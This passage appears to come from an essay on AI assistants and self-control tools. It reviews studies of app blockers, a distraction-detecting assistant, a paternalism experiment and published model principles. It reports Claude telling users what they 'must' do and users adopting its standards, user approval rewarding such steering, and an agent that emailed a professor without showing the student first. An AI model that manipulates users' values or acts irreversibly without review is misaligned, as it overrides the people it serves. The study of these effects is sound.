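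The argument for following what Ruth wants at noon is strongest when she has asked for the block herself. Gul and Pesendorfer say that their approach leaves no room for paternalism, since a policy can help people only by meeting a demand for commitment they already have. They also accept that judging welfare by choices makes no sense for naive people, who may turn down commitments by mistake. Their theory therefore supports hiding the site when Ruth asks, but doesn't justify an assistant hiding it from users who haven't asked.

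## How self-control tools and AI assistants restrict options in practice

Software that removes temptations is already common. Lukoff and colleagues cite a review by Lyngs and others of 367 digital self-control tools. About 60% of the tools on Google Play blocked apps, and about half of those for the Chrome browser removed or toned down distracting features, for example by hiding Facebook's newsfeed.

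Designers of these tools have struggled most with how strict to make them. Stricter tools generally cut screen time more, but they also frustrate people, who may then give up on them. Users of HabitLab, a research tool with easier and harder settings, tended to start with the harder settings and drift towards the easier ones, while still hoping to return to the harder ones. If Ruth did the same, it might only be because she had grown tired of the lock, but her assistant might infer that the videos now tempt her less.

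### A lock with an off switch

Lukoff and colleagues built SwitchTube, a YouTube app, to avoid this choice between weak and strict tools, and tested three versions of it. The Explore version opened on an endless page of recommendations, played the next video automatically and added the word "viral" to every search. The Focus version opened on a search box, with recommendations off by default and no autoplay. The Switch version let people move between the two at any time.

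A lock that Ruth can undo with one tap leaves the videos on her menu. In theory, then, the Switch version should help only if hiding the recommendations also makes them less tempting. Lukoff and colleagues think hiding them had this effect. They believe that people with good self-control mostly avoid temptations instead of resisting them, and that the search box kept the triggers out of sight.

They recruited 46 people from their survey who wanted to change how they used YouTube. Each person used each version for a week. The app asked for ratings from 1 to 7 after sessions of at least 30 seconds. The table gives the median ratings.

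| | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes in the app that week | 117 | 145 | 107 |
| Videos started | 16.5 | 11 | 11 |
| Felt in control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Felt satisfied | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Use supported personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

People spent the most time in the Focus version, yet rated it above Explore on all three questions, so anyone who judged the versions by minutes would have picked the wrong one. The log also doesn't measure lapses very well, because a long session might be a yoga class the user had searched for.

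The Switch version scored highest, although its lead over Focus was statistically significant only for satisfaction. Participants seem to have wanted flexibility more than commitment, even though they all wanted to change their habits. One said, "Even if you don't use it, having the option is always good." But everyone used the Switch version last, after two weeks of practice. The recommendations also weren't personalised, so they were probably less tempting than YouTube's own.

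The ratings might partly reflect saved effort, since a user who has to keep ignoring recommendations may feel less in control. But a user who has just given in may feel the same, and the app collected no responses about the hours people spent trying not to open it.

Lukoff and colleagues might be able to run a better test on their data by comparing sessions from the Focus week with Switch sessions in which the user never left Focus Mode. The screen looked the same in both, but in the Switch sessions the recommendations were one tap away. If ignoring them took effort, we would expect lower ratings for the Switch sessions, provided the two sets of sessions were otherwise alike.

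### Checking the screen against a plan

Choi and colleagues' assistant leaves all of the user's options available. The user types what they intend to do, and a language model asks up to two questions to make the plan more specific. If Ruth typed "study", it might ask which subject and then which materials she would use.

Every two seconds, the model compares the user's plan with what is on her screen. It produces a distraction score between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as off-task. If she stays off-task for four seconds, the assistant shows a polite message asking whether she would like to return to her plan. It repeats the message every 30 seconds until she does, then praises her. She can mark a message as mistaken, and the model takes her correction into account for the rest of the day.

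The assistant identifies distractions from the user's plan, so it doesn't need a list of bad websites. If she says she is taking a break to watch YouTube, it will treat her work messages as the distraction.

Choi and colleagues tested the scoring on about 77 hours of activity, spliced together from recordings of different tasks. With simulated corrections from users, the model classified 88% of moments correctly. Of the moments it labeled off-task, 96% were off-task, but it missed about a quarter of all off-task moments. The opening questions helped a good deal. Without them or any corrections, accuracy was 81%.

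In a three-week trial, 22 students and job seekers each spent one week with this assistant, one with a simple reminder that repeated their plan every 25 minutes, and one with a program that only logged what they did. They were off-task 10.4% of the time with the assistant and 16.6% with the reminder. They also rated their activity as matching their plans slightly better with the assistant (4.44 out of 5, compared with 4.23). However, they found the assistant more disruptive than either alternative.

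The same scoring method triggered the messages and measured the results, so any kind of distraction it overlooks neither triggered a message nor counted in the results. But people's own ratings also improved, which suggests that they did stick to their plans more.

This trial could detect fewer or shorter lapses, but it was unlikely to detect saved effort. Suppose Ruth writes all afternoon while struggling to ignore the video site. Her off-task share is zero, and because the assistant sends messages only once she has drifted, it stays silent unless it makes a mistake. She might still benefit from having stated her plan at noon, which many participants found useful in itself.

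A weekly questionnaire about concentration came closer to measuring effort. Participants averaged 3.74 out of 5 with the assistant, 3.34 with the reminder and 2.90 with logging alone. But both watching videos and fighting off thoughts of them would lower such a score. It would help to ask participants after each session how hard it was to stay on task, and then look only at sessions with no off-task time. To find out whether removing options saves effort, the trial would also need a version of the assistant that blocks sites.

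### Lunch chosen by someone else

Everyone in these trials had agreed to use the tool. People may feel differently about a restriction that someone else chooses for them. Krawczyk and Woźny argue in *An experiment on temptation and attitude towards paternalism* that people's reactions to such restrictions can help distinguish the two readings.

They offered 199 people in Warsaw, mostly students, a free lunch of either a burger or turkey with vegetables. In an earlier survey, 135 other people split about evenly on which they would rather eat now but strongly preferred turkey for their diet over the next year, and they tended to find the burger more tempting.

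Each participant picked a menu for a stranger: burger only, turkey only or a free choice between the two. About 67% gave the stranger a free choice, 20% imposed the turkey and 13% imposed the burger. Participants also decided how much to reward another stranger for each menu that stranger might pick for them. They could give up to 5 zloty (a little over one euro), and the experimenters tripled the amount.

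A person who finds it an effort to resist a burger will be glad of a turkey-only menu. A person who simply indulges will resent the menu if they want the burger by lunchtime. If they want the turkey, they would choose it anyway, so they have no reason to reward the restriction more than a free choice. Krawczyk and Woźny found that a substantial minority of participants did reward restrictions more than free choice, and concluded that the results favour the view that self-control takes effort.

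Their detailed figures make this less convincing. While 33 people rewarded the turkey-only menu more than a free choice, 39 did the same for the burger-only menu. For someone tempted by the burger, the willpower-cost reading predicts that turkey only will rank first, free choice second and burger only last. Only 14 people gave that ranking, and 29 gave the exact reverse. A few people may find turkey more tempting, but probably not that many. Some who rewarded the burger-only menu may have been rewarding a stranger for guessing their taste or sparing them a decision, and people who rewarded the turkey-only menu could have had the same motives.

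The timing is also a problem, because participants set the rewards after seeing the dishes but before learning which menu they had. If the burger was going to be most tempting when they had to choose, someone who feared giving in a few minutes later might also have been grateful for the turkey-only menu. The experiment therefore gives some support to the view that people value a restricted menu because it spares them the effort of resisting temptation, but less than Toussaert's experiment with the tempting story does.

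It is more informative about an assistant's authority to restrict options. If an assistant had given everyone the turkey-only menu, 114 of the 199 people would have valued it less than a free choice, judging by their rewards, and 33 would have valued it more. Most people had said in the survey that turkey was the better long-term diet, but that didn't mean they wanted someone to impose it.

People who wanted restrictions for themselves were also more likely to impose them on someone else. About 21% of participants committed in advance to a dish for a later session. Around half of them had restricted the stranger's menu, compared with 28% of the other participants. A designer who relies on blocking programs may similarly overestimate how many users would welcome one.

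### Assistants that pass judgement on habits

Some users invite an assistant to decide what is good for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation might lead the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

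Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, occurring in about 8% of them. In one group of moderate cases, users asked about their spending, gaming, social media or substance use. Claude told them what they "should" and "must" do and prescribed rigid routines, without asking what mattered to them. Users often agreed and adopted Claude's standards.

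An assistant that learns a user's preferences could corrupt its evidence about her commitment utility by giving its opinion of her habits. Suppose the assistant tells Ruth that watching videos in the afternoon is a waste of her life, and the next day she asks it to hide the site. Her request may be sincere, but it would partly reflect the assistant's influence. The assistant should therefore give more weight to goals she stated before it offered any opinion.

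Approval ratings won't reliably reveal the problem. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that users approved of the moderate and severe cases more often than of conversations in general. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice and showed signs of regret. An assistant that learned from immediate approval might become more willing to decide for people.

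Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since one conversation rarely shows what a user did next. They also stress that deferring to someone isn't always bad. A user who asks for a strict routine and still wants it a month later may be getting the help they need.

### Acting without asking first

An assistant can also overstep even when it does what the user asked. *Assistant or Actor?*, by Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), reports a study in which 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can read files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. In one task, the agent emailed a professor without first showing the student the message.

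Students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. Their trust was lowest for the email, at 3.10. One student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, which is when people regret letting the agent act even though it did the job competently.

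Students didn't react this way to every high-stakes task. They were happy for the agent to check which version of an assignment was ready to submit, because they could check the answer themselves. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want a say when an action is irreversible and others will see it. Students also thought the agent had done the email task least well, which may explain part of the difference.

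Ruth's block ends at six and normally affects only her, so she would probably want to supervise it less closely than an email. But if the assistant hides a messaging app, her colleagues may wait all afternoon for a reply. The assistant could show her at noon what will stop working and until when, and ask her to confirm. If it asks again at three whether she still wants the block, that gives her an easy way to cancel it when she is most tempted.

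These questions matter more now that assistants can act on tempting options themselves. As Pochampally and colleagues note, general-purpose agents such as OpenAI's Operator browse the web and send email for their users. An agent with access to a user's shopping accounts could find a product and fill in the forms, removing delays that might have deterred a tempted shopper. An approval prompt protects well against purchases the user doesn't want, but much less well against those they want at midnight and regret in the morning, because the tempted user is the one who approves them. A spending limit that the user sets in advance and can't immediately raise would protect against both.

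### What developers' rules would permit

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, an assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company says its models should help users "make their own best decisions" and give critical feedback when it is called for, but avoid steering them in pursuit of an agenda.

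These principles seem to allow an assistant to hide the video site when Ruth asks. They also allow it to ask why she wants the block, or to point out that she has missed her target three days in a row. Hiding the site from a user who has never mentioned a problem would be hard to justify, because the assistant would be acting on a guess about that user's goals. Offering that user a lock seems fine if they can easily decline.

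The hardest case comes at three o'clock, when Ruth asks for the site back. Respecting her autonomy could mean keeping the promise the assistant made at noon or obeying her now. The assistant can settle this in advance by asking her, when she requests the block, what it should do if she changes her mind and whether an urgent need for a tutorial should count as an exception.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also commits the company to optimising responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This would rule out suggesting funny clips to Ruth just to keep her online. How much more it covers depends on how the company measures benefit. If Ruth always resists a tempting suggestion, it adds nothing to her time on the site, so a check based on viewing time would not flag it, but on the willpower-cost reading it still makes her afternoon worse. To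 apply the rule fully, OpenAI would need to ask users about temptations they resisted as well as those they gave in to.

Published principles don't guarantee how an assistant will behave. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses it in training, but warns in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude may not always live up to it. A company that lets its assistant block sites or spend money should therefore also enforce the user's limits in ordinary software, so that they hold even if the assistant convinces itself or the user that they should be lifted.
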